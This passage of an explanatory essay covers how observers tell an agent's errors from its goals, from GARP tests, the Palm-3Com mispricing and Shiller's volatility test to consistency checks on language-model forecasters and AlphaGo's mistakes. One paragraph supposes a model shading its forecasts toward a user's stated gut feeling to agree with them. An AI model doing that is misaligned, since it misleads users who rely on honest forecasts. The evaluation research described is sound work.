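The theorem also limits what the test can show. If a record satisfies GARP, some goal fits it perfectly, and as Andrews points out, no further test of the same purchases could reject the agent as irrational in this sense. But many goals usually fit, and the agent's real goal may not be among them. The two routing agents that add 12 minutes for left turns, one because it dislikes them and the other because of a false belief, both pass the test because their choices are equally consistent. A single trip down the 40-minute road cannot fail the test, because there is no other choice for it to contradict.

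People often fail this test. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, examined an experiment in which 154 people each divided a budget 50 times at changing prices, and only 20 of them satisfied GARP. This doesn't show that the other 134 lacked stable preferences, since one slip in 50 choices can be enough to fail. Economists therefore also measure how badly a record fails, by calculating how far they would have to shrink the agent's budgets before the contradictions disappear. The shopper's budgets would have to shrink to about 78% of their size, compared with an average of 87% in the experiment. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, averaged more than 99.7% in a similar study, but that study used only two goods and relatively few budgets, which gave the model fewer chances to contradict itself.

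### The price of Palm

Financial economists apply the same idea to prices. According to the law of one price, the same asset cannot sell at two prices at once, because traders would buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one until the two were equal. The best-known apparent violation began on 2 March 2000.

3Com, a profitable maker of networking equipment, owned Palm, which made handheld computers. That day 3Com sold about 5% of Palm's shares to the public. It planned to spin off the other 95% by the end of the year, giving its own shareholders about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. An investor who wanted Palm shares could buy them directly, or buy 3Com shares and wait, which would also provide a stake in 3Com's other business.

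Palm closed at $95.06, which made the Palm shares behind each 3Com share worth 1.525 × $95.06, or about $145. But 3Com closed at $81.81, down from $104.13 the day before. The difference implied that the rest of 3Com was worth minus $63 a share, or minus $22 billion. Yet a share cannot be worth less than zero, because shareholders can never lose more than they put in. 3Com also held more than $10 a share in cash and securities.

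In *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, Lamont and Thaler (2003) presented this as a pricing error that avoids the joint hypothesis problem. Palm's business carries the same risks whether an investor owns it directly or through 3Com, so those risks cancel. They wrote that "we do not need to agree on a model of asset pricing" to agree that one 3Com share should be worth at least 1.5 Palm shares. They found clearly negative values of this kind in six of 18 similar cases between 1996 and 2000.

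Lamont and Thaler did not claim that traders could easily collect the $63. To bet on the gap closing, a trader had to sell Palm short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, and few Palm shares were available to borrow. This shortage explains how the gap lasted for months even though newspapers wrote about it the next day. It doesn't explain why investors paid more than $2.5 billion for Palm shares when they could have bought Palm more cheaply through 3Com. Lamont and Thaler called these buyers irrational, but their use of the word included people with "very strange preferences". Under that definition, even a clear violation of the law of one price does not show whether the buyers made an error or had a hidden goal.

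*A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles* (Cherkes, Jones and Spatt, 2024) argues that buying Palm shares directly did not give investors the same thing as buying them through 3Com. Direct owners could lend their shares to short sellers, who paid fees of up to 60% a year. 3Com could not lend its Palm shares because it had not registered them for public trading.

In their example, a Palm share costs $100, the spinoff is a year away, and $28 of the price reflects the fees the owner can collect until then. A 3Com shareholder has a claim only to the remaining $72, so the 1.5 Palm shares behind each 3Com share are worth 1.5 × $72 = $108, not $150. If the spinoff is six months away, the fees account for about $14, and the figure rises to 1.5 × $86 = $129.

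Fees of that size would not have closed the gap on 2 March. Taking 28% off $145 leaves $104, still well above 3Com's price of $81.81. The fees would have to make up at least 44% of Palm's price, and more if 3Com's other business was worth anything. Cherkes and colleagues reach such a figure by adding doubt about the spinoff, which depended on a tax ruling and which 3Com's board could delay or cancel. From minute-by-minute prices that day, they estimate that a $1 move in Palm went with a move of only $0.44 in 3Com, far below the $1.50 that the simple calculation implies. Fees of 35% a year would produce this if investors thought the spinoff could come at any time between about five months and more than eight years later. That is a lot of doubt about a spinoff planned for the same year, but Cherkes and colleagues cite a study in which prices never came together in 30% of 84 comparable cases.

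Events in May support their account more directly. After trading closed on 8 May, 3Com announced that it had the tax ruling and would hand over the Palm shares on 27 July. If lending fees were keeping Palm's price high, this news should have lowered it, because the fees would end sooner. The next day Palm fell by almost 10% and 3Com rose by more than 10%, although part of 3Com's rise may have come from a share buyback it had also announced. On average, 3Com had moved by $0.90 for each $1 move in Palm before the announcement, and it moved by $1.30 afterwards. The fees that option prices implied owners of Palm shares would earn between August and November fell from about 28% a year before the news to about zero after it.

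Cherkes and colleagues acknowledge one remaining puzzle. A borrowed share goes to a new buyer, who can lend it again, but somebody must end up holding it without lending it. That investor earns no fees, so 3Com looks like the better purchase. They answer that an investor pessimistic enough about the spinoff could still sensibly prefer Palm, which is an assumption about what those investors believed. The fees also don't show that $95 was a sensible price for Palm, since short sellers paid them expecting the price to fall.

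Lamont and Thaler did not need a model of risk, but they assumed that a Palm share inside 3Com was the same good as one outside it. The evidence from May suggests that the two were different goods, and that at least part of the apparent error was the observer's mistake.

### Checking answers that nobody can grade

The same method can find errors in AI systems that know more than the people checking them. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) look for groups of questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even if nobody knows the answers. If a system's answers break that relation, at least one of them is wrong, though the observer can't tell which.

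The first system tested was Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. It rates each position from −1, a certain loss, to 1, a certain win. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game, so the rating should not change. In 200,000 randomly generated positions of this kind, the rating changed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a game between masters, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, then put the chance at 0% once Black had made that move.

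Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before answering reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A program designed to look for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did, so a low failure rate on ordinary positions can be misleading. A hidden goal probably doesn't explain these failures, because Leela's builders designed the rating to estimate the result of the game, and the result cannot depend on which way round the board is.

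Fluri and colleagues then asked two OpenAI language models about future events. The researchers scored each contradiction in the answers from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| Check | What consistent answers must satisfy | Strong contradictions, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong contradictions, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
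| Paraphrase | Different wordings of a question get the same answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Forecasts for later years never move in an impossible direction, such as a slower sprint record | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | The chance of A given B, times the chance of B, equals the chance of B given A, times the chance of A | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Repeating identical questions showed that random variation accounted for less than a fifth of the strong contradictions in the paraphrase check. In another check, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail but granted it when the suspect's criminal record was made worse. This check assumes more about the goal than the others do. Probabilities have to add up whatever a forecaster wants, but a worse record should count against bail only if the judge is trying to do roughly what the law intends.

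Scores of this kind are hard to compare across checks, so Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure a contradiction by the profit a trader could be sure of making from it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election, and will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if that party wins. A trader who sells it both bets collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, so is guaranteed at least 20 cents. Paleka and colleagues used a more elaborate betting market, and counted a failure when the guaranteed profit was at least as large as the profit from a forecaster whose chances for an event and its opposite added up to 110%. By that standard, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed the negation check on 58% of questions taken from forecasting websites.

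More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. On the same kind of question, the correlation between inaccuracy and the size of the contradictions was 0.92 for a check on conditional probabilities, but only 0.14 for a check on "either A or B" questions. But when Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to remove one kind of contradiction, neither its accuracy nor its performance on other checks reliably improved. A forecaster could also pass several of the checks by answering 50% to everything.

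Newer models still contradict themselves. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's next-day return would fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate session. One set of answers gave a 40% chance to a small loss, 38.33% to a small gain, and 81.67% to a small move in either direction. The first two add up to 78.33%, so a trader could buy the two separate bets and sell the combined one, with a third of the money at stake on each, and make about 1.1 cents per dollar whatever the stock did. The average guaranteed profit per dollar at stake ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2.

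Andrews and Sarkar also looked for the causes of GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions. The model gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, so chance was not the main cause. The contradictions grew when they added a remark that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning, and grew much more when that person mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was about 70%. The contradictions almost disappeared when they put all 14 questions about a stock in one prompt.

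This last result suggests that the model was able to give consistent answers. If its goal was to forecast accurately, some of its separate answers were probably errors in the sense used here, because it could have given better ones. But a model whose goals also include agreeing with the person asking might lean towards 70% on purpose. Its forecasts would then contradict each other while still serving its goals. Andrews and Sarkar caution that the answers may not correspond to what a model believes. Contradictory forecasts cannot all be correct, but the contradiction does not show that the model was trying to forecast accurately.

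Other results are mixed. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) found that most models already handled mutually exclusive and nested events correctly. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on forecasting questions. The training reduced the model's guaranteed losses to a trader by 15% overall but increased them by 46% on the negation check.

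Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, trained a model to read GPT-5.1's reasoning on related forecasting questions and revise the answers together. This cut contradictions by 82–90%, depending on the check, and reduced the usual measure of forecasting error by 9.3%. An untrained model given the same task removed every contradiction but made the forecasts about 4% less accurate. Consistency is therefore a poor substitute for accuracy. For example, a forecaster could be certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow without ever contradicting itself.

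### Describing the options as the agent sees them

In the parking example, the observer assumed that bay A is the same option all day. Suppose the agent was following the shade when it moved from A to C in the morning, to B at noon and back to A in the evening. Then its preferences never formed a circle, and the $3 paid for three moves that it wanted.

An observer can explain away any contradiction in this way, by finding some difference between two options that looked the same. Shah's utility function is the extreme case, because it treats every act after every history as a separate option, so nothing an agent does can conflict with anything else it does. The test can therefore find a contradiction only if the observer decides which differences the agent could plausibly care about. In the Palm case, the difference that mattered was the right to lend a share. Economists found it by looking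 at lending records and the rules on unregistered shares, because they could not have found it from the closing prices of Palm and 3Com.

The problem is worse with language models, because it is unclear what their options are. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the classical theory is about one agent choosing within explicit budgets, whereas tests on language models treat the prompt as the budget and the output as the purchase. Andrews proposes giving the model a fixed role, such as weather forecaster, and looking for contradictions only within that role. He would count it as a violation if rewording the prompt changed the model's answer. That seems right for a question about the chance of rain, but it is less clear for a request for advice, where the model may learn something from the wording about what the person wants.

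Some forecasts also affect what they predict. If a bank's customers hear that it will probably fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure, while a reassuring forecast could have kept the bank open. Whichever forecast the customers hear could turn out to be accurate. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their checks, which put related questions to separate copies of a model, cannot handle such cases.

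### Agents that cannot rank everything

Even when the options are correctly described, an agent can look inconsistent because it has no view about how some of them compare. Suppose the routing agent has two plans for the day. Plan A is fast and plan B avoids schools, and the agent prefers neither to the other. If it were exactly indifferent, making A one minute faster would make it prefer A. But it may still have no preference between B and the faster version of A, even though it prefers the faster version to the original. Philosophers call preferences with gaps like this incomplete.

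No utility function can describe such an agent. It has no preference between A and B, so they would need equal utility. It also has no preference between B and the faster A, so those would need equal utility too. Both versions of A would then have equal utility, yet the agent prefers the faster one.

Writers on AI safety have often said that mathematical "coherence theorems" rule such agents out. They say that an agent that cannot be described as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse than another available strategy in some way the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that none of the theorems they cite shows this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, assumes that the agent's preferences are complete.

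The usual argument for complete preferences is another money pump. An agent with plan A is offered plan B in exchange, and is then offered a version of A that is one minute slower in exchange for B. It has no objection to either swap, so it may accept both and end up a minute worse off. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Having given up A, it refuses the slower version and keeps B. This rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, because it didn't prefer the slower A to B.

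The philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues that the rule is unjustified at the moment the agent needs it. Plan A is no longer available by then, so having once had it should not affect the agent's choice between B and the slower A. Thornley responds that this is a claim about what would be rational, while the AI safety argument is about how advanced systems will actually behave. They could well follow the rule, since it protects them from losses and has no drawbacks for them. Thornley does accept that such an agent will act as though its preferences were complete once it has turned down a wide enough range of options, but this could take a very long time or never happen.

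This makes false alarms possible. Suppose someone at the depot sees the agent swap A for B without hesitation and concludes that it values them equally. If the agent then turns down a faster version of A and keeps B, that person will think it has needlessly given up a minute, but it has made no error. An agent can also avoid every money pump without having a utility function for the observer to discover.

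## Second test: how strange would the goal have to be?

An agent's choices can fit a stable goal that is still implausible. A dislike of left turns explains the routing agent's 40-minute trip if the agent would accept more than 10 extra minutes of travel to avoid them. If it takes a four-hour road instead, it would have to be willing to accept more than three and a half extra hours to avoid the same turns. Neither choice contradicts anything else the agent has done, but the second explanation requires a much stranger preference. An observer can work out how strong the preference would have to be, then check whether anything else about the agent makes a preference that strong likely.

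### Do stock prices move too much?

Shiller (1981), in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?*, applied this reasoning to the US stock market. A share is worth the dividends it will pay, discounted because investors would rather have money sooner. Shiller calculated what the right price would have been each year for someone who knew all the later dividends and discounted them at one constant rate. Call this hindsight price *p**, and the actual price *p*. If investors forecast well, *p* is their best forecast of *p**, and

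*p** = *p* + *u*,

where *u* is the forecast error. A good forecaster's errors are not correlated with the forecasts, because anyone who noticed that their high forecasts tended to be too high would lower them. The variances therefore add up:

var(*p**) = var(*p*) + var(*u*).

Since var(*u*) can't be negative, the actual price should vary no more than the hindsight price. Shiller compared a market that breaks this rule to a weather forecaster whose forecasts swing much more than the temperature does.

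Stock prices exceeded this limit by a wide margin. After removing inflation and long-run growth, Shiller found that the Standard and Poor's index had a standard deviation of 50.1 between 1871 and 1979, compared with 9.0 for its hindsight price. For the companies in the Dow Jones index from 1928 to 1979, the figures were 355.9 and 26.8. Even the Great Depression hardly moved the hindsight price, because the Standard and Poor's dividends fell substantially below trend in only four years. Anghel and Caraiani (2021), in *Stock Prices Still Move Too Much For Dividends But Less So*, repeated the test on data from 1963 to 2018 and found that the excess had shrunk by a third but was still large.

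The weak point is the assumption of a constant discount rate. If investors require a higher return in some years than in others, prices can move a lot while dividends stay steady. Shiller accepted that for any prices, some series of discount rates would fit, so he asked how far the rate would have to swing. For the Standard and Poor's index, the rate averaged 4.8% after subtracting growth, and its standard deviation would have to be at least 4.36 percentage points. Two standard deviations either side of the average give a range from about −4% to 13.5%. At the bottom of that range, investors would be holding stocks they expected to lose money on. Shiller thought such swings were too large to believe.

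Fama replied that volatility tests are useful for showing that expected returns vary, but "give no help" on whether they vary for rational reasons. Shiller's own numbers support this reply. When he used the ratio of dividends to price to predict the next year's return on the same index, the predictions had a standard deviation of 4.42 points, very close to the 4.36 needed to explain the volatility. The two sides could therefore agree on how much expected returns varied and still disagree about why. In the review essay *Volatility Tests and Efficient Markets*, Cochrane sided with Fama, arguing that the variation looked more like a sensible response to the business cycle than fads.

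One way to judge between them is to check whether the rational explanation requires investors to hold stocks at an expected loss, the strangest thing it might imply. Fama reports that when he and Kenneth French used dividend yields to forecast returns, the forecasts were rarely negative and never more than two standard errors below zero. That counts somewhat in favour of rational investors. But Fama conceded that it would not persuade a believer in bubbles, who could say that average stock returns are so high that a bursting bubble only lowers the expected return to a small positive number. If the forecasts had been negative, a defender of efficient markets could have said that no theory requires them to be positive. The argument stalled because neither side could set a limit on how much sensible prices could move without knowing the discount rate.

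### How much a rational belief should move

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, found a limit of this kind for beliefs. They consider a forecaster who gives a probability π that some event will happen and revises it as news arrives, until the answer is known. They measure uncertainty by π(1 − π), which is 0.25 when π is 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain. They measure the belief's movement by the sum of the squared changes in π. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the initial uncertainty.

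To see why, let π be today's belief and π′ tomorrow's. A rational forecaster can't expect to revise a belief in a particular direction, because someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today. So E[π′] = π, and the expected squared change is

E[(π′ − π)²] = E[π′²] − 2πE[π′] + π² = E[π′²] − π².

The amount by which uncertainty should fall overnight is

π(1 − π) − E[π′(1 − π′)] = π − π² − E[π′] + E[π′²] = E[π′²] − π².

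Each day's expected movement equals that day's expected fall in uncertainty. Since the uncertainty ends at zero, the falls add up to the initial uncertainty.

*A New Test of Excess Movement in Asset Prices* (Augenblick and Lazarus, 2023) illustrates the rule with someone forecasting whether two fair coins will both land heads. The initial belief is 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, which happens half the time, the belief drops to zero, a movement of 0.0625. If it lands heads, the belief rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or zero, for a total movement of 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty.

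Suppose a forecaster's belief follows the path 0.5, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 1. The changes are 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, and their squares add up to 2.89, more than 11 times the expected 0.25. This still doesn't prove that the forecaster is irrational, because the news may have kept reversing. A rational belief of 0.9 can fall to 0.1 at most one time in nine, since any more often would pull the average of tomorrow's beliefs below 0.9 even if the belief rose to 1 the rest of the time. Multiplying the highest possible chances of the five steps gives the whole path a chance of at most about 1 in 13,000. That would be strong evidence that a forecaster picked in advance was irrational. But observers usually notice a path like this because it stands out among many, and someone who looks through tens of thousands of rational forecasts could well find one.

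An average over many questions is harder to explain away. Suppose an observer collects every forecast that started at 50%, covering 100 unrelated questions, and the average movement is 0.40. If movement has a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions, the average has a standard error of 0.03, so it is five standard errors above the expected 0.25. The forecaster must be overreacting, in the sense that its high beliefs tend to come back down and its low ones tend to go back up. The observer can conclude this without knowing what the news was or what the right probability was on any day.

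Passing the test proves much less, because a forecaster can pass while ignoring all the news. A forecaster who says 50% until the answer comes out, then switches to 0% or 100%, has a movement of exactly 0.25 every time.

### When the observer sees only prices

Market prices, unlike a forecaster's reports, mix beliefs with preferences. Suppose one contract pays $1 if the stock market does badly, another pays $1 if it does well, and their prices are $0.90 and $0.10. An investor who valued every dollar equally would have to believe that the bad state had a 90% chance. Call this the price-implied belief, π*. If a dollar is really worth φ times as much to investors in the bad state as in the good one, then

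π*/(1 − π*) = φ × π/(1 − π),

where π is what they actually believe.

Augenblick and Lazarus ask what happens when the two prices keep swapping, so that π* moves between 90% and 10%. If φ is 9, the investors' beliefs still swing widely, because a price of $0.90 implies a belief of 50% and a price of $0.10 implies a belief of 1.2%. The investors repeatedly switch between thinking the bad state as likely as not and almost ruling it out.

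A larger φ does not make these swings any easier to explain as rational. With φ equal to 1, a rational belief can fall from 90% to 10% at most one time in nine and rise back at most one time in nine, so the chance of a round trip is at most 1 in 81. With φ equal to 9, the belief can fall from 50% to 1.2% about half the time but rise back at most one time in 41, so the chance of a round trip is still at most 1 in 81. Increasing φ raises the maximum chance of the fall and lowers the maximum chance of the rise by the same factor.

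Preferences do permit some extra movement, however. Suppose the person forecasting the two coins values a dollar three times as much if both land heads. The price-implied belief then starts at 50%, and its average movement is 0.3125, more than the 0.25 that the rule for beliefs allows. An observer who applied that rule directly to prices would wrongly conclude that a rational person was overreacting.

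To find out how much extra movement preferences can explain, Augenblick and Lazarus compare the real world with an imaginary one in which the bad state happens as often as prices imply. The rule holds exactly for price-implied beliefs in the imaginary world. In the real one the bad state happens less often, but prices take the same routes to each ending with the same relative frequency. Only the mix of endings differs. From this they prove that the average movement can exceed the initial uncertainty by at most

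(π*₀ − π₀) × π*₀,

where the zeros mark the initial beliefs. If π*₀ is 50%, the average movement can be at most 0.25 when φ is 1, 0.375 when φ is 3 and 0.45 when φ is 9. Even if investors valued a dollar infinitely more in the bad state, it could not be more than 0.5.

Observers can therefore work out the smallest φ that would make the movement they see consistent with rationality. In an earlier version of the paper, *Restrictions on Asset-Price Movements Under Rational Expectations* (2022), Augenblick and Lazarus describe this as inverting the logic of the joint hypothesis problem. They assume investors are rational and use the data to infer how extreme investors' preferences would have to be.

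### What the S&P 500 options showed

Augenblick and Lazarus applied the test to options on the S&P 500, which are contracts whose payment depends on where the index stands on a set date. They used 4.3 million prices from 1996 to 2018 to calculate the implied probability that the index's return would land in each of several ranges, most of them five percentage points wide. They then compared neighbouring ranges. For example, they calculated the implied probability of a loss if the index ended between 5% down and 5% up. Using minute-by-minute prices from 30 days, they estimated that trading noise accounted for about a third of the excess movement.

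After they removed it, the average movement was still more than twice the initial uncertainty. To account for that much movement, a dollar would have to be worth about 55 times as much to investors in the lower range as in the range just above it. Allowing for sampling error, the figure would still have to be at least 9.8. In the earlier example of the $100 stock, investors who were somewhat averse to slumps valued a dollar only 1.3 times as much in a slump that left the stock 40% lower. For five of the seven pairs of ranges that Augenblick and Lazarus relied on, their best estimate was that no value of φ would be enough. However, for the two pairs nearest the middle, the data were consistent with believable preferences, and in 2016–2018 there was no excess movement.

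This is a much tighter test than Shiller's. It allows interest rates and the risk investors face to vary over time. It also rules out the popular explanation that fear of rare disasters drives prices, because that fear can't explain why the implied chance of a 5–10% gain, rather than a slightly smaller one, keeps changing so much. In *Excess Movement in Option-Implied Beliefs* (2025), a later version of the paper, Augenblick and Lazarus conclude more broadly that the index itself is significantly too volatile.

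A defender of rational investors can still argue that φ changes during the life of an option. If investors always thought the bad state had a 50% chance, but φ swung between 9 and 1/9, price-implied beliefs would swing between 90% and 10%. Augenblick and Lazarus answer that φ compares the value of dollars on a fixed future date, so a rational investor's estimate of it should not keep reversing either. In one set of simulations, they let φ start at 3 and end anywhere between 1 and 9 as investors gradually learned its value. This raised the average movement by only 0.015.

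That answer is evidence against rational changes in φ, but it does not show whether the investors misjudged the odds or how much they would later value a dollar. Augenblick and Lazarus therefore looked at what else happened in months with a lot of excess movement. Those months tended to follow strong stock returns and to have share prices unusually far from their normal ratio to dividends, which suggests overreaction. Excess movement had no detectable link to swings in an estimate of investors' risk aversion. But that estimate comes from a model of preferences, so they could have missed a change in preferences that the model leaves out.

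The test also treats the market as one agent, so it may detect an error that no single investor made. If optimists set the price one week and pessimists the next, the market's implied belief can swing back and forth even though neither group changes its mind. Augenblick and Lazarus accept that disagreement among investors may be part of the explanation.

Evidence that people misread news makes error more plausible. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people revised their beliefs too much when the evidence was weak, in experiments, sports betting and financial markets. In an abstract experiment, researchers can calculate the right answer, so they can identify a mistake without a theory of what investors want.

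### Does a goal help to predict the agent?

Economists can call a φ of 55 extreme because they have other evidence about how much people dislike risk. Nobody has similar evidence about which preferences are normal for AI agents, whose goals depend on how developers trained them. Researchers have therefore studied the more basic question of whether describing a system as pursuing a goal predicts its behaviour better than describing it without one.

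*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes a system either as a "device", by a rule that turns its inputs directly into outputs, or as an "agent", by the goal it tries to achieve. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is one or the other, based only on how it behaves. The paper demonstrates the method on objects moving around a small grid.

For each proposed goal, MacDermott and colleagues consider agents that pursue it with different degrees of reliability, from hardly at all to perfectly. They pick the degree that best predicts the system's behaviour, then score the goal by how much better this predicts the behaviour than assuming the system chooses at random.

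Suppose the routing agent makes ten trips, each time choosing between two roads, one of them 10 minutes faster. It takes the faster road on every trip except the original 40-minute one, the only trip where the faster road has left turns. Each halving of the probability of the agent's choices counts as one bit.

| Description of the agent | Chance it gives to these ten choices | Advantage over random choice |
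|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 1 in 1,024 | 0 bits |
| Wants speed, but slips one time in ten | 1 in 26 | 5.3 bits |
| Wants speed, dislikes left turns and never slips | Certain | 10 bits |

If the agent could only be choosing at random or trying to be fast, and the observer thought these equally likely before seeing the trips, the observer should afterward think a desire for speed about 40 times as likely as random choice. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, the agent scores about 0.53 bits per trip for speed, out of a possible 1.

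However, a description can easily predict the trips better than random choice does. If the ring road was faster on every trip except the original one, and the agent took it on all those trips, then describing the agent as a device that usually takes the ring road would predict the trips about as well as describing it as an agent that wants speed. To tell these descriptions apart, the observer needs trips on which the ring road is slower.

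### When the real goal is not on the list

These measures can detect only goals that the observer has thought of. Suppose that on five of the ten trips the faster road has left turns that the agent counts as 12 extra minutes, while on the other five it has none. The agent takes the slower road on the first five trips and the faster road on the rest. It does exactly what it wants every time, but it takes the faster road only half the time, so its score is zero if speed is the only goal on the list. The observer would wrongly conclude that the agent was choosing at random.

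When the missing goal matters less often, its effects look like errors instead. In the table, an agent that wants only speed would have to slip one time in ten to explain the 40-minute trip. The observer infers these slips because their list is missing a goal, even though nothing went wrong in the agent. Shiller's test has the same weakness, because an investor who requires different returns at different times looks like a bad forecaster to someone who assumes the required return is constant.

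An observer with a short list of goals mistakes goals missing from the list for errors. A longer list does not by itself let the observer tell the two apart, because adding a goal can never make the best fit worse. If the list includes a reward for doing whatever the agent does, every agent gets a perfect score, and the observer mistakes errors for goals.

One compromise is to penalize each goal for its complexity, usually by halving its probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. In the table, the dislike of left turns improves the prediction by 4.7 bits compared with speed and occasional slips. If it takes 6 extra bits to describe, the observer should still prefer slips, by about 2.5 to 1. But if the agent makes another trip and again gives up 10 minutes to avoid left turns, the advantage grows to 7.5 bits, even after the observer raises the slip rate to fit. The dislike of left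 turns is then the better explanation, by almost 3 to 1. However, the 6-bit penalty is the observer's own estimate of how odd such a dislike would be. With a 10-bit penalty, the observer would still call both trips mistakes.

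## What errors look like when the goal is known: chess and Go

The rules of chess and Go define winning, and developers train game programs to win. An observer therefore has to guess far less about a program's goal than the depot does about its routing agent's. These games show whether superhuman agents still make errors, and how a weaker player can prove it.

### Winning by half a point

In Go, two players place stones on a board, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Go players had already noticed that AlphaGo tended to give away points late in games it was winning. Anyone who judges a move by the points it gains would call those moves mistakes.

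DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis explained after the game that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning, not its margin, according to VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017). If one move wins by 1 point 90% of the time and another wins by 10 points 80% of the time, AlphaGo picks the first. According to Irpan (2016), AlphaGo learns only from whether it won, so it isn't trading points for safety. Points affect its choice only when they affect the chance of winning. Once every sensible move seems certain to win, its objective gives no reason to prefer a move that keeps a lead of 2.5 points to one that cuts the lead to 0.5.

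Some of the moves that gave away points may still have been errors. In the forum thread *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, the Go player Bill Spight objected that a smaller lead leaves less room for a later error, and that AlphaGo's estimate of its chances could itself be wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AlphaGo's lead is one point smaller than it estimates. If that happens, it still wins with an estimated lead of 2.5 points but loses with one of 0.5. Giving away the two points would then lower its chance of winning by one percentage point, which is an error even for an agent whose only goal is to win.

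DeepMind could explain the narrow wins because it had chosen the objective. Developers of other AI systems also know what they rewarded in training, but the reward is rarely as simple as a win or a loss, and the system may have learned a different goal.

### The fourth game against Lee Sedol

In 2016, AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the previous decade. It won the first three. In the fourth, Lee's move 78 surprised the commentators. WGBH's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reports the account of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who said that AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79, when it estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and that the estimate "dived on move 87". Hassabis had first written that AlphaGo "thought" it was doing well, then clarified that he meant only the output of its value network,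 which estimates who will win. AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

The fall in the estimate does not prove that move 79 was an error. A player that accurately estimates its chance of winning at 70% should still lose three times in ten. The fall also doesn't show when the error happened. Go has no dice or hidden cards, so the result of perfect play from any position is already settled. A good move can preserve a won position but can't create one. If Lee's move 78 really won the game, then AlphaGo's position was already lost, and its mistake came earlier.

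Human analysis helped locate the mistake. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reported the next day that Redmond, an American professional, had gone back over the game and become convinced that move 78 did not work. If Redmond was right, AlphaGo had a good reply at move 79 and missed it. DeepMind's researchers were still trying to understand why. According to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, Hassabis said AlphaGo had given a vanishingly small probability to Lee playing move 78. That explains why AlphaGo did not anticipate the move, but not why it answered badly after Lee played it.

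Late in the game, AlphaGo also played some strange moves that lost points. Its objective could explain these, because losing by 20 points is no worse for it than losing by two, so a trick that works once in a hundred games is better than a solid line that always loses. But Lee answered accurately, and the objective alone doesn't show that these moves were AlphaGo's best chance against a player that strong.

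In the fifth game AlphaGo seemed to blunder again, when its move 58 let Lee kill a group of its stones. *Challenge Match*, a commentary by the professional player Fan Hui, reports that AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning had barely changed. Two moves later, the dead stones made an attack at the bottom of the board work that would have failed before. By move 68 the estimate was above 70%, and AlphaGo went on to win. Fan still thought that move 58 was foolish for anyone looking for the best move, and that AlphaGo may have missed a chance to settle the game.

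The steady estimate is weak evidence that move 58 was sound, since the estimate was also high just after the real mistake in game four. The win doesn't prove the move was sound either, because Lee made what Fan considers a tremendous blunder at move 79. An agent's later judgement can expose an error only if the agent eventually recognises it.

In Go this took eight moves, and DeepMind had a record of the estimate at every one. An agent that plans a company's investments might not learn for years that a decision was bad. By then so much else could have changed that nobody could tell whether the decision was to blame.

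### Positions with known answers

In chess positions with up to seven pieces on the board, an observer can check a move against perfect play instead of relying on anyone's judgement. Programmers calculated perfect play for all these positions by working backwards from every possible checkmate. They stored the answers in endgame tablebases, which give the result of each position and the moves that achieve it. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), which uses tablebases to study human mistakes, points out that ordinary chess programs choose strong moves but usually cannot guarantee that those moves are correct.

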